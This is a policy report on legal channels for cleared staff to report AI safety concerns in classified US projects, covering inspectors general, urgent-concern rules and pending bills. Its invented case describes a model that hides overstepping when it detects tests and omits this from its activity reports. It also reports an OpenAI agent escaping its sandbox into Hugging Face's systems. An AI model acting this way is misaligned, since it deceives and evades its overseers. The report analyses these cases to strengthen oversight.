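# Protected channels for cleared staff to report AI safety concerns

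## Why classified AI work needs its own reporting route

A protected channel lets people lawfully report concerns that involve classified information, keeps that information secure and shields them from punishment for reporting. Information is classified when a government formally restricts it because its release could damage national security. US intelligence officers and military contractors already have such channels. As defence and intelligence agencies adopt artificial intelligence (AI), the question is whether such a channel can also work for the people who build, test and run AI systems on classified projects.

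Cleared staff are government employees, company employees and contractors who hold a security clearance and work with classified information. They may be the first people to see that a model behaves dangerously, and sometimes the only ones. Any proposed reporting channel is of little use unless it takes their warnings to someone who can act on them and who does not answer to the project leadership, meaning the officials and executives who direct the project, up to the highest official responsible for it.

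### Clearances, need to know and compartments

The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its release could do. A clearance is the government's finding, usually after a background investigation, that a person is fit to see material up to a given level. Under Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, the person must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a "need to know", meaning that their official work requires that particular information. An analyst who studies missile fuel therefore has no right to read about a classified AI project, even with a Top Secret clearance, unless their work requires it.

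Compartments narrow access further. A compartment is a restricted programme whose information is open only to people on its access list. The officials who run the programme generally control that list, and in some cases the programme's existence is also secret.

Together, these rules exclude nearly everyone a worried employee would normally turn to. Journalists hold no clearance, and neither do most academic and independent AI researchers. A researcher who kept a clearance from an old consulting job would still have no need to know. Most government officials, however senior, have no need to know either. The Espionage Act makes it a crime to wilfully pass national defence information to a person not entitled to receive it, with no exception for disclosures in the public interest.

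Leaving the secrets out rarely helps, because the listener can't check a bare warning that some government AI system is misbehaving. The details that would make the warning credible (which model, on which network, doing what) are likely to be classified.

Staff with a concern about a classified AI project can raise it mainly with others on the access list, most of whom work for the project. The officials who decide who may hear about a programme can be the ones a report would embarrass. Congress has authorised a few outside recipients, chiefly inspectors general and the House and Senate intelligence committees, to take classified complaints, but they may not have the expertise to understand a report about an AI model.

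### Classified AI work in 2026

Much of the 2026 argument over secrecy in AI policy concerns the White House's 2 June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, President Donald Trump told several agencies to develop a classified process for testing how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US signals intelligence and cyber agency, decides which models meet the threshold for "covered frontier models", frontier models being the most capable of their day. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. However, they cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and may not learn the result, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out.

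The order is public, but the tests are secret, and so is the threshold, which officials will share with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework that governs how companies take part is unclassified but still unavailable. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials met their 1 August deadline but would not disclose the contents. Only participating companies would get the details, according to three people familiar with the discussions cited in Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The White House had still not published the framework on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed which models it covers and who may read it among the unknowns.

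An employee who works on these reviews can therefore be under two kinds of secrecy. Criminal law covers classified test results. Other information is covered by the confidentiality, insider-risk and nondisclosure terms that the White House order attaches to model access, and breaching those would more likely lead to dismissal than prison. Models under review would be kept in high-security environments with detailed logs of who opens them, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). This is a sensible precaution against the theft of a powerful hacking tool, but the logs would also help a manager work out which employee had noticed a worrying result.

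Secrecy also reduces the number of people who could catch a mistake. Hickok (2026) argued in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a developer's staff may never learn how their own model scored if they lack clearances. She also objected that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. A commentator quoted in the forum post *Trump signs executive order for AI testing prior to frontier* said that most laboratory staff have no clearance. If that is right, an employee with a clearance cannot discuss a classified result with most colleagues.

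Some of this secrecy is a choice. Publishing the hacking tests could help attackers, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) noted. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, observed that US export-control rules have for decades stated public thresholds, such as bit lengths for encryption, while the government kept its assessment methods classified. Campus Technology reported that five Democratic senators similarly asked the administration on 3 August for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, on which agencies make the decisions and whether independent experts take part. A public threshold would help staff as well as companies, since an engineer who does not know the threshold cannot tell whether a result has crossed it.

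The order deals with tests of hacking ability. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), also from June, covers the everyday use of AI by soldiers and intelligence officers. In it, Trump told the agencies concerned to make the most advanced models broadly available to national security staff without delay, and to ensure that the systems they adopt are reliable and controllable. The main text is public, but it provides for a classified annex within 90 days and for standard testing methods "at appropriate classification levels" within 120, so outsiders may never see some of the methods. Readers also can't learn from the public text which models run on which classified networks, or for what purpose.

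The White House memorandum makes commanders, directors and agency heads accountable for keeping the use of AI lawful. This leaves a subordinate whose concern is about a commander with no obvious place to report it. The memorandum defines "AI incident response" to cover malfunctions as well as attacks, but the term does not appear in any of its public instructions.

Only fragments of what agencies do with the models have become public. At a conference in August, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said the agency wanted access to all the models on the market. According to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026), he did not name the companies involved, list the models in use or disclose whether the NSA had received an unreleased one, and it was unclear whether companies had begun to hand over models under the June order. The article also cited New York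 Times reporting that the NSA was already experimenting with versions of Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. NSA staff were using it to test the defences of US military networks and to see how well it could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

Civilian testers have moved the same way. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, has signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*. The *CAISI Letter* (2026) from Senator Budd's office addresses reports of a directive that CAISI stop publishing its test findings.

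Company employees do part of this work on government projects. The fullest public account is OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), about its contract to deploy models in the Pentagon's classified environments. OpenAI promised that cleared engineers would help the government, with cleared safety and alignment researchers "in the loop". It published extracts from the contract, including limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and said that work for intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a new agreement. It did not say how many staff were cleared, or what a safety researcher should do about a danger that the government prefers to ignore. OpenAI said it could end the contract if the government broke the terms, an option that individual employees do not have.

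Reporting a concern to the employer is awkward in any case. NSPM-11 tells agency heads to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026) wrote in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that many readers thought this was aimed at Anthropic, which was in dispute with the Pentagon over limits on military uses of its models. Reporting a danger is different from refusing a use, and nothing in the public memorandum penalises it. But a company that could lose a classified contract still has a reason to hesitate before passing an employee's complaint to the customer.

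During a test in July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped from its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI software. According to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, before it knew who was responsible; OpenAI acknowledged its part on 21 July; and by the end of the month watchdog groups were calling on Congress to investigate. This public response began with a victim that was free to disclose what had happened. If a similar incident occurred on a classified network, there might be no outside victim, and the staff who read the logs might be the only people who could report it.

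The public texts of the two June documents do not create a reporting route for those staff. Older laws on classified complaints still apply, and Congress has begun to consider a more specific measure. In July the House passed its version of the annual defence bill by 216 votes to 212, which does not by itself make it law. The bill provides for a Pentagon-wide programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities, which would include whistleblower protections, according to Lau and colleagues.

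### An invented case

The following case is invented. An engineer at an AI company holds a Top Secret clearance and works inside a compartment, on a model the company has adapted for a classified government programme. While comparing logs, the engineer finds that the model hides behaviour from its testers. It stays within its limits when a task looks like a test, but in ordinary operation it sometimes oversteps them and omits this from its activity reports. The engineer then learns that the programme manager knew of the finding and left it out of a briefing to the senior officials who will decide whether to expand the model's use.

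The engineer could be wrong. The logs may be faulty, or the manager may have judged the finding too uncertain to put before busy officials. Also, nobody may have broken a law. Somebody competent has to examine the evidence to settle any of this, and the evidence sits on a classified network, inside a compartment whose members mostly work for the programme manager. The senior officials could order a review, but they know about the project from the manager's briefings. The company's cleared executives could raise the matter, at some risk to the contract.

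### The five jobs of a channel

For the engineer's finding to lead anywhere, a channel has to do five jobs:

1. Define what counts. The engineer needs to know beforehand whether hidden model behaviour qualifies as a reportable danger when no rule forbids it, and whether a company employee may report at all.
2. Choose a recipient. That person or office needs the clearance, access to the compartment and enough technical skill to read the logs.
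3. Move the report securely. The logs cannot travel by ordinary email, and the engineer must be able to send them without exposing secrets or inviting reprisal, which includes dismissal, demotion and loss of a clearance.
4. Get the report past project leadership. If the programme manager, or an official above the manager, can stop the report, edit it or keep the recipient off the access list, the channel fails in exactly the situation that calls for it.
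5. Produce a decision. Someone has to judge the finding and, if it holds up, order a fix, a pause or a corrected briefing, before the model's use expands.

Three proposals would do some of these jobs. One would give an inspector general the clearances and mandate to oversee classified AI projects. An inspector general is a watchdog office inside a government body that reports to both that body's head and Congress. Another would let cleared staff report to an AI safety institute, a government body such as CAISI that tests advanced models and employs people who can read the technical evidence. The third, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would prohibit reprisal against people who report AI dangers or violations. It was introduced in the US Senate on 15 May 2025 as S. 1792.

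## Deciding which concerns count and who may report them

The definition of a reportable concern can decide a case before anyone reads the evidence. An employee who misreads the definition may lose protection from reprisal, and an official who wants to stop a report can argue that the concern doesn't qualify. US law and recent bills define reportable concerns in several ways. Depending on the definition, the employee has to show a broken law, a danger, or a fault in a particular kind of government work.

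### The wording of each threshold

An inspector general can process a complaint for delivery to Congress only if it raises an "urgent concern". The statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community*, defines this as a "serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or Executive order, or deficiency" in the funding, administration or operation of an intelligence activity. The matter must concern national security and must not be "a difference of opinion concerning public policy matters". Lying to Congress about an intelligence activity or wilfully withholding a material fact from Congress also qualifies, as does reprisal for reporting an urgent concern.

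If an intelligence agency runs the hypothetical engineer's programme, the finding probably qualifies. A model that oversteps its limits and omits this from its activity reports is a serious problem in an intelligence activity, even if nobody has broken a law. The manager's silence is harder to fit in because the clause on withholding covers only information withheld from Congress, and the manager kept the finding from senior officials. The clause would apply if the manager had given a congressional committee the same incomplete briefing.

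The Inspector General of the Intelligence Community (IC IG), who oversees programmes under the Director of National Intelligence, can also take ordinary complaints, which have to meet a lower standard. These complaints may concern breaches of laws or rules, mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or a danger to the public. The manager's omission could count as mismanagement. But an ordinary complaint does not start the procedure for delivery to Congress.

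Other laws protect only reports of lawbreaking. California's general whistleblower statute, for example, covers public and private employees who report a breach of any federal, state or local law or regulation (Bullock and Arnold, 2025, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*). The engineer's report would probably not qualify, since no law plainly requires a model to behave the same way in tests and in operation. If the company had knowingly made false promises to the government about the model's behaviour, that might be fraud, but the engineer may never have seen the contract.

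"Substantial and specific danger" is the main US standard that does not depend on lawbreaking. Under the federal civil service statute, an employee must "reasonably believe" that the disclosure is evidence of such a danger to public health or safety, so harm to national security alone does not fit the wording. The engineer's evidence is specific because it identifies the model, the behaviour and the logs. Whether the danger is substantial depends on what the model is used for. A model that sorts satellite images may threaten nobody when it exceeds its limits, while one that can issue commands on a power or weapons network might threaten many people.

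Bullock and Arnold also listed looser standards. Federal law protects railway workers who report "a hazardous safety or security condition" in good faith. A Colorado bill would have protected AI workers who had reasonable cause to believe that a developer's activities posed a substantial risk to public safety or security.

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* defines an "AI violation" as either a breach of federal law connected with AI or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. This definition fits the invented case better than the civil service standard does, because it includes national security and because the manager's silence is itself evidence of a poor response. The engineer would not have to prove that the danger was substantial, since the bill also protects reports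 of conduct that a worker "reasonably believes" to be an AI violation.

The bill's other term, "AI security vulnerability", means a security lapse that could let someone acquire state-of-the-art AI technology by theft or other means. The engineer's finding does not meet this definition, because hidden behaviour does not by itself help anyone acquire the technology. Finding the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, on an unprotected server would qualify.

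California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, sets the highest threshold for protection. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), the law protects safety disclosures only where the risk is "catastrophic", meaning more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. The engineer could not connect a few omitted log entries to harm on that scale unless the model controls something very dangerous.

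### When the facts change

The table gives the likely result for the original case, assuming an intelligence agency runs the programme, and for three variations. Lawyers could dispute several of the entries.

| Threshold | Original case | Evidence is only a forecast | Run outside the intelligence agencies | Dispute over acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent concern | Probably passes | Doubtful | Fails | Probably fails |
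| Violation of law | Probably fails | Fails | Probably fails | Fails |
| Substantial and specific danger | Depends on the model's job | Passes only if harm reasonably seems likely and serious | As in the original case | Doubtful |
| AI violation (Senate bill) | Passes if the engineer reasonably believes the danger is substantial | Passes only if harm reasonably seems likely and serious | As in the original case | Doubtful |
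| AI security vulnerability (Senate bill) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Catastrophic risk (SB 53) | Probably fails | Passes only if the forecast is of a disaster | Probably fails | Probably fails |

In the forecast variation, the engineer has not yet seen the model overstep its limits, but experiments suggest that the next version will do so once it has wider network access. Danger standards suit this kind of evidence best, because a danger is a harm that has not happened yet, but they still exclude guesswork. In 2008, in the case of a dismissed US Park Police chief, a federal appeals court said that judges should weigh how likely, imminent and serious the harm is. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, expected that the Senate bill would probably not protect reports of "highly speculative future harms". The engineer would have a better chance of meeting the urgent-concern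 test by reporting a present deficiency, such as the programme's lack of any test that can catch the behaviour.

Moving the project to another department changes the result even if the model, evidence and level of secrecy stay the same. If a military logistics command ran it, the finding could not be an urgent concern, because supplying troops is not an intelligence activity. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Classified Complaints* limits urgent-concern filings with that office to civilian and contractor staff of four defence intelligence agencies, including the NSA. The logistics engineer could still send the office an ordinary classified complaint. Staff who test models in classified settings for CAISI would have the same difficulty, because its parent, the Commerce Department, is not part of the intelligence community.

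In the last variation, the manager reports the finding in full. The senior officials read it and decide that one overstep in 10,000 tasks is tolerable, but the engineer disagrees. This looks like a difference of opinion on public policy, which the urgent-concern definition excludes. Under the Senate bill, the officials could say they had considered the danger and responded appropriately. If the engineer instead believed the true rate was one in 100 and the official figure came from a faulty test, that would be a dispute about evidence, which the exclusion for policy opinions should not cover.

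Purely technical disagreements may need a different procedure. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) recommended a dissent process like the one at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, where a panel of three, ideally experts from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the disputed question. She proposed it for a single government-run project to build AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in every cognitive field, but smaller classified projects could use the same process.

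### The 2019 complaint about the President

In August 2019 an intelligence employee complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, in a telephone call to help Trump's re-election campaign. The employee had heard about the call from White House officials. Michael Atkinson, then the IC IG, judged the complaint credible and urgent. On 26 August he sent it to Joseph Maguire, the acting Director of National Intelligence, who by statute had seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees.

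Maguire's office asked the Justice Department whether he had to. The department's Office of Legal Counsel, whose opinions executive agencies treat as binding, concluded in *“Urgent Concern” Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) that he did not. It issued a classified version on 3 September and a public one three weeks later.

The argument depended on the definition of an urgent concern, which at the time had to involve an intelligence activity "within the responsibility and authority of the Director of National Intelligence". The lawyers took this to mean the gathering of intelligence, counterintelligence and other operations by agencies under the director's supervision. They argued that the President is not a member of the intelligence community and that the call was diplomacy. Atkinson had reasoned that the director's duties include protecting elections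 from foreign interference. The lawyers replied that an inspector general may review how intelligence agencies do that work but may not investigate the interference itself. They concluded that the complaint was not an urgent concern, so there was no duty to forward it. The complaint went instead to the Justice Department's Criminal Division, which answers to a presidential appointee.

Maguire held the complaint back. On 9 September Atkinson told the committees that it existed, without revealing its contents, and the dispute soon became public. The committees received the complaint on 25 September, about three weeks after the deadline. The House impeached Trump in December, the Senate acquitted him in February 2020, and Trump dismissed Atkinson that April.

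Congress amended the relevant part of the Inspector General Act twice in 2022, according to notes in the U.S. Code's *Additional provisions with respect to Inspectors General of the intelligence community*. In March it gave the inspector general who receives a complaint "sole authority" within the executive branch to decide whether the complaint is an urgent concern. In December it replaced the requirement that the matter involve classified information with the wording about national security. The IC IG's own statute now includes both changes, and its definition of an urgent concern no longer contains the phrase that the 2019 opinion depended on.

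Staff who look up the law may miss the new definition. Congress reorganised the Inspector General Act in December 2022 using a text from 2021, so the main text of the section still has the old definition, with the amendments in a note. The copy on Congress.wiki also has the old definition, but the Pentagon inspector general's public guidance gives the new one.

The amendments should prevent the Justice Department from overruling an inspector general as it did in 2019. But they kept the words "intelligence activity", which could still exclude some AI complaints. If a White House official who knew about the hidden behaviour ordered the engineer's programme to expand, a lawyer could argue that a complaint about the order was about someone outside the intelligence community, as in 2019. However, the Office of Legal Counsel accepted that outsiders' conduct can count if they conspire with intelligence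 staff or defraud an intelligence agency. A complaint about a company that faked safety results for such an agency would therefore probably be covered.

The NSA's secret assessments of commercial AI models may not count as intelligence activities. In 2019 the lawyers relied partly on Executive Order 12333, which defines intelligence activities as those that intelligence agencies may carry out under that order. The assessments come from a different order, signed in June 2026, and a lawyer could describe them as product testing. That argument may well fail, since the NSA is an intelligence agency, but it could delay a report while officials settled it. The lawyers also distinguished foreign threats from an agency's handling of them, so a complaint is harder to dismiss if the employee writes "this programme failed to test the model properly and left the result out of its briefing" rather than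 "this model is dangerous".

Giving inspectors general sole authority also makes the outcome depend heavily on who holds the post. A May 2025 complaint accused Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, of withholding classified information for political reasons, which her office denied. Whistleblower Aid (2026), which represents the complainant, quotes a June 2025 finding by the inspector general's office that the allegations, if true, would amount to an urgent concern. The inspector general at the time, Tamara Johnson, found one allegation not credible and could not assess another, according to Newsday (2026). Her successor, Christopher Fox, wrote that he would probably have decided that the same allegations were not an urgent concern, in which case lawmakers would never have received them. Lawmakers got the complaint in February 2026, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's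 *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026). The statute bars judicial review of these decisions, so an AI engineer who received an answer like Fox's could not challenge it in court.

### How broad the standard should be

The main reason for a broad standard is that many AI dangers break no law. In one hypothetical case from Bullock and Arnold, a company's tests show that its new model can plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its own staff consider easy to get around, and it misrepresents the test results in public. A prosecutor might find a suitable charge after a disaster, but until then nobody can be sure that the company has done anything illegal. An employee protected only when reporting illegal conduct would have to guess whether the protection applied. That would be harder on a classified project, because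 the employee could not describe the facts to an ordinary lawyer.

Sayidali and colleagues made a similar point about the OpenAI model that escaped from its test and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen the escape and warned a government body.

Bullock and Arnold advised California against protecting reports of any breach of a company's own safety rules, because this would discourage companies from adopting strict rules. The same incentive would exist inside a classified programme, where a manager who wrote fewer rules would face fewer reports.

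The objections to a broad standard are practical. Every report about a classified model needs a cleared reader with the right access and some technical skill, and such people are scarce. If hundreds of weak reports arrive, serious ones will wait. An employee who has lost an argument about military uses of AI could also report the decision as a safety concern. Bullock and Arnold acknowledged a related risk in the private sector, where an overly broad law might let disgruntled staff pass technical secrets to competitors.

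Critics of the 2019 complaint say something like this has already happened. *DNI Tulsi Gabbard Exposes Conspiracy Used by Congress to Impeach President Trump* (2026), published by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, accused Atkinson of relying on second-hand information and biased witnesses. This is the administration's own account of a complaint against the President and should be read as such. The 2019 legal opinion records that Atkinson had noticed signs of political bias in the complainant and still found the allegations credible. A partisan or resentful employee can be right about a model, so it makes more sense to check the logs than to examine the employee's motive.

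Some evidence suggests that a danger standard is workable. Federal whistleblower law has used "substantial and specific danger" for decades, and Sayidali and colleagues noted that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. But most of that experience comes from ordinary civil servants, because the statute excludes the main intelligence agencies. It is of little use for predicting how many reports a classified AI channel would receive.

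The federal law that protects contractors' employees covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Hastings-Woodhouse worried that such a danger would be hard to prove for AI, since experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are and when they might come. Drawing on an earlier proposal, she suggested that the law should also protect disclosures made in the "reasonable belief" that they would reduce the probability of a catastrophic incident.

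Her wording would help with forecasts. An engineer who thought there was a 2% chance that the next model would escape human control could not easily call that danger specific, but could reasonably believe that telling a competent reviewer would lower the chance. But the wording would filter out very few policy disputes, because anyone who thinks officials have accepted too much risk can also reasonably believe that disclosure would reduce it. On a classified project, the protection would have to be limited to disclosures to authorised recipients, or an employee could use the same reasoning to justify going to a newspaper.

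A channel can set one threshold for accepting a report and a higher one for sending it to Congress. Under its statute, the IC IG already accepts a wide range of ordinary complaints but reserves delivery to Congress for urgent concerns. An AI channel could similarly accept any report based on a reasonable belief that a model poses a serious danger, and require stronger evidence before the report goes to Congress. Protection from reprisal should depend on what the employee reasonably believed when reporting. If it depended on what the recipient later concluded, few people with uncertain evidence would come forward.

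The definition should also cover withholding important safety evidence from the officials who decide how a model is used. The urgent-concern definition already treats withholding facts from Congress as serious in itself. Applying the same principle to facts withheld from senior officials would let the engineer report the manager's omission without first proving how dangerous the model is.

### Who may report

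A good definition does not help someone the channel leaves out. AI projects mix agency officials with company engineers and outside specialists, and existing laws treat them differently. A channel for classified AI work should cover at least five groups:

1. Federal staff. Employees of intelligence agencies can file urgent concerns, while most other federal employees have only the ordinary routes. The Senate bill may not help either group, because its definition of "employer" covers those engaged in commerce and does not mention government agencies. An AI channel should be open to staff of any department that does classified AI work.

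2. Company employees. The urgent-concern law covers employees of "a contractor to the intelligence community". A company that volunteers a model for an NSA assessment may have no such contract, which leaves its staff in doubt. Anyone may send the IC IG an ordinary complaint, but that provision promises confidentiality and freedom from reprisal only to intelligence community employees. Coverage should depend on a person's access to the classified work, whatever agreement the company has signed.

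3. Contractors who work for themselves. A consultant with a personal contract is not obviously an "employee of a contractor". The Senate bill expressly includes independent contractors, and a classified channel should too. As Sayidali and colleagues pointed out, the bill leaves out unpaid testers and academics, some of whom are well placed to notice a problem.

4. People on loan. The urgent-concern law includes employees "assigned or detailed" to an intelligence agency, so a CAISI scientist lent to the NSA could use it. The Senate bill restrains only an employer that pays the person. If a company lends an engineer to an agency and keeps paying the salary, the bill would not restrain the agency manager who sends the engineer home for reporting. The rules should bind the host as well as the employer.

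5. Former staff. Some people will speak only after they have left. Former employees can report urgent concerns that arose while they were employed, and the Senate bill also covers them. Since a change to the law in 2024, a person who no longer holds a clearance can still lawfully give classified information to the IC IG, provided they follow the security procedures. They may not take documents home to do it. A former engineer may therefore have to report from memory and tell the investigators which logs to look for.

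## An inspector general with clearance to oversee AI

Intelligence staff and contractors can already lawfully give classified information to an inspector general, so these offices are an obvious place to report concerns about a classified AI project. Their investigators can question witnesses and demand records, and the offices must by law tell Congress about serious problems. But their staff probably know little about examining AI models. Each office also covers only part of the government, and none can order a project to stop.

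### From complaint to Congress

Two statutes govern urgent concerns. 50 U.S.C. 3033, which PolicyRisk reproduces as it stood in April 2026, sets the rules for the IC IG. 5 U.S.C. 416, in Congress.wiki's copy, sets nearly the same rules for other inspectors general and specifies which office can take complaints from which staff. Besides the IC IG, the Justice Department's inspector general can take urgent concerns from the FBI's staff and contractors, and the Pentagon's can take them from staff and contractors of the four defence intelligence agencies, including the NSA. An engineer whose company works for the NSA can therefore report to either the IC IG or the Pentagon's inspector general.

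The procedure has six steps:

1. Filing. The employee submits the complaint in writing, or the inspector general's staff write down a spoken one if writing is not feasible. The four defence intelligence agencies have their own inspectors general, who can accept a complaint on behalf of the Pentagon's and must pass it on within seven calendar days.
2. Confirmation. The employee confirms the intention to report to Congress, and the next deadline runs from that date. Until a 2024 amendment, the IC IG's deadline ran from the day the complaint arrived. An employee who doesn't know about the change could wait for a decision that is not yet due.
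3. Credibility review. The inspector general has 14 calendar days from confirmation to decide whether the complaint appears credible, and also decides whether it is an urgent concern.
4. Transmission. If both answers are yes, the inspector general sends the complaint to the head of the agency. For the IC IG, this is the Director of National Intelligence.
5. Delivery. The agency head has seven calendar days to forward the complaint to the intelligence committees. The head may add comments but has no right to hold it back.
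6. Notice. The inspector general must tell the employee about each of these actions within three days.

A credible complaint should reach Congress about three weeks after the employee confirms it. Under section 416, an agency head who sees a conflict of interest returns the complaint to the inspector general. The inspector general then sends it to the Director of National Intelligence and, if the agency is part of the Pentagon, to the Secretary of Defense.

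If the inspector general does not find the complaint credible, or forwards an inaccurate version, the employee may contact the intelligence committees directly. The employee must first send the agency head, through the inspector general, a statement of the complaint and notice of the plan to contact Congress. The employee must then get and follow the agency head's instructions for contacting the committees securely. Neither statute sets a deadline for these instructions, so a slow reply could delay this contact for weeks.

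Under the IC IG's published flowchart, this fallback is available only for complaints that meet the definition of an urgent concern but do not appear credible. If the IC IG decides that hidden model behaviour is not an urgent concern, the procedure in the chart ends, and the office only considers whether to look into the matter another way.

Section 3033 also lets anyone who has submitted a complaint "under this section" tell any member or staff member of the intelligence committees that they have done so, and on what date, without needing permission. This appears to cover ordinary complaints as well as urgent concerns. The right does not extend to the complaint's contents, but a committee that knows a complaint exists can ask the inspector general what has happened to it.

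Even if the engineer's complaint did not qualify as an urgent concern, the finding could still reach Congress by another route. If the IC IG investigates the complaint and finds a "particularly serious or flagrant" problem, the office must report it to the Director immediately, and the Director must send the report to the intelligence committees within seven calendar days. However, the law sets no deadline for the investigation.

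### The Director's power to stop an inquiry

The Director of National Intelligence can forbid the IC IG to start, continue or finish any investigation, inspection, audit or review if the Director determines that this is necessary to protect vital national security interests. Within seven days, the Director must send the intelligence committees a suitably classified statement of the reasons. The Director must tell the IC IG when the statement is sent and provide a copy as far as protecting intelligence sources and methods allows. The IC IG may then send the committees comments on the statement.

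A Director could plausibly justify banning an inquiry into a secret AI programme, for example by arguing that it would reveal a model's hacking abilities to too many people. The committees would know within a week, but section 3033 gives them no power to restart the inquiry. They would have to put pressure on the Director through hearings, budgets or new legislation.

The text granting the Director's power covers inquiries and does not mention the separate duty to forward credible complaints. On a plain reading, the Director could block an investigation of the engineer's model but would still have to deliver the engineer's complaint to the committees. The committees would then have a serious allegation but no independent findings to help them judge it.

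### Access on paper and in practice

Section 3033 lets the IC IG speak to any employee or contractor of an intelligence agency and gives the office "direct access" to all records about the programmes it oversees. An agency cannot refuse access merely because the material is highly classified or compartmented, so the engineer's programme manager could not use the access list to keep investigators out. If staff refuse to cooperate, the Director must take administrative action, which can include dismissing them or ending a contract.

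Other provisions weaken these rights. The IC IG may enter an intelligence agency's premises only after reasonable notice to the agency's head and in coordination with the agency's own inspector general. The IC IG can subpoena a company's records and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena, but cannot subpoena a government agency. In the invented case, the IC IG could subpoena test results on the company's own computers but would have to rely on the agency's cooperation to get logs on the government's classified network.

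That cooperation is sometimes slow. In his office's *Semiannual Report* (2026), covering October 2025 to March 2026, Christopher Fox, Inspector General of the Intelligence Community, reported "substantive delays" in getting information from intelligence agencies and their inspectors general. His office has no direct technical access to most records held outside the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). It often has to request them from units that may be "closely associated with or even led by" the people under investigation, which creates opportunities to conceal evidence. Fox said that without secure systems for direct access, the delays would probably continue and would affect urgent concerns too.

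When a complaint is about an AI model, relying on the programme manager's own staff to collect the logs is a serious problem. The staff can leave out the entries that matter, and an investigator who has never seen the full set may not notice. Requesting the logs would also tell the manager that somebody had complained.

Other departments have had worse disputes. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security told Congress that the department had "systematically obstructed" the office's work, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group critical of the Trump administration. The department had denied or withdrawn the office's access to at least eight databases, which in one case impeded a criminal investigation.

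If the IC IG has tried every alternative and still cannot get important documents, the office must report this to the intelligence committees, so an agency that withholds documents cannot keep the dispute from Congress indefinitely.

### The complaints so far

Intelligence staff rarely used the urgent-concern procedure at first. The Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Whistleblower Law Has Been Used Infrequently* summarises a 2009 study by ODNI's inspector general, which counted ten complaints in the ten years after the law took effect in January 1999. The CIA and Pentagon inspectors general received four each, and those at the Justice Department and ODNI received one each. The offices judged three complaints urgent and credible and notified Congress of all three. They found six others not credible, and the summary does not account for the tenth. None of the offices described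 a complaint as fraudulent or made in bad faith.

Between October 2025 and March 2026, the IC IG's hotline received 1,177 contacts. Of these, 318 were complaints, up from 169 complaints in the same months a year earlier. ODNI's own staff made 111 of the complaints, members of the public made 101, and 17 came from the NSA and 14 from the CIA. The office referred 134 complaints to other bodies. By the end of March, it had closed 43% of the 318.

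The Office of the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community also completed 11 investigations in this period and had 30 open at the end. It counted two of the 11 as substantiated and nine as unsubstantiated or unfounded, although its detailed list describes one of the nine as partially substantiated. In one substantiated case, a contractor helped others cheat to obtain a professional certificate. In the other, an employee used a Top Secret computer system to promote a private business. Six of the 11 concerned alleged reprisal, including the partially substantiated one. Judging by their case numbers, more than half of the 11 appear to have begun in 2022 or 2023.

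None of the public summaries concerns an AI system. The investigators usually work on personnel disputes, contracts and timesheets, where the evidence is mostly emails, invoices and interviews. They would need other skills to find out whether a model behaves differently when it detects a test.

The office received seven urgent-concern complaints in the same six months and sent none of them to Congress. (The count leaves out the complaint about Gabbard, which dated from May 2025.) The results were as follows:

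| Result | Complaints |
|---|---|
| Not an urgent concern | 3 |
| Complainant not eligible to use the procedure | 2 |
| Complainant withdrew the intention to report to Congress | 1 |
| Still open | 1 |

One of the three rejected complaints was about the handling of a workplace discrimination case, which has little to do with intelligence. Fox rejected the other two largely on the evidence. One complainant alleged that a former employee had told a subordinate to spy on Americans. Fox found that no spying took place, that witnesses contradicted the complainant and that the agency had no records supporting the allegation. The other complainant alleged abuse of authority, and Fox considered the claims about officials' motives to be speculation. His office received more evidence in that case after the 14-day review ended, and said it might still look into the matter under its general powers.

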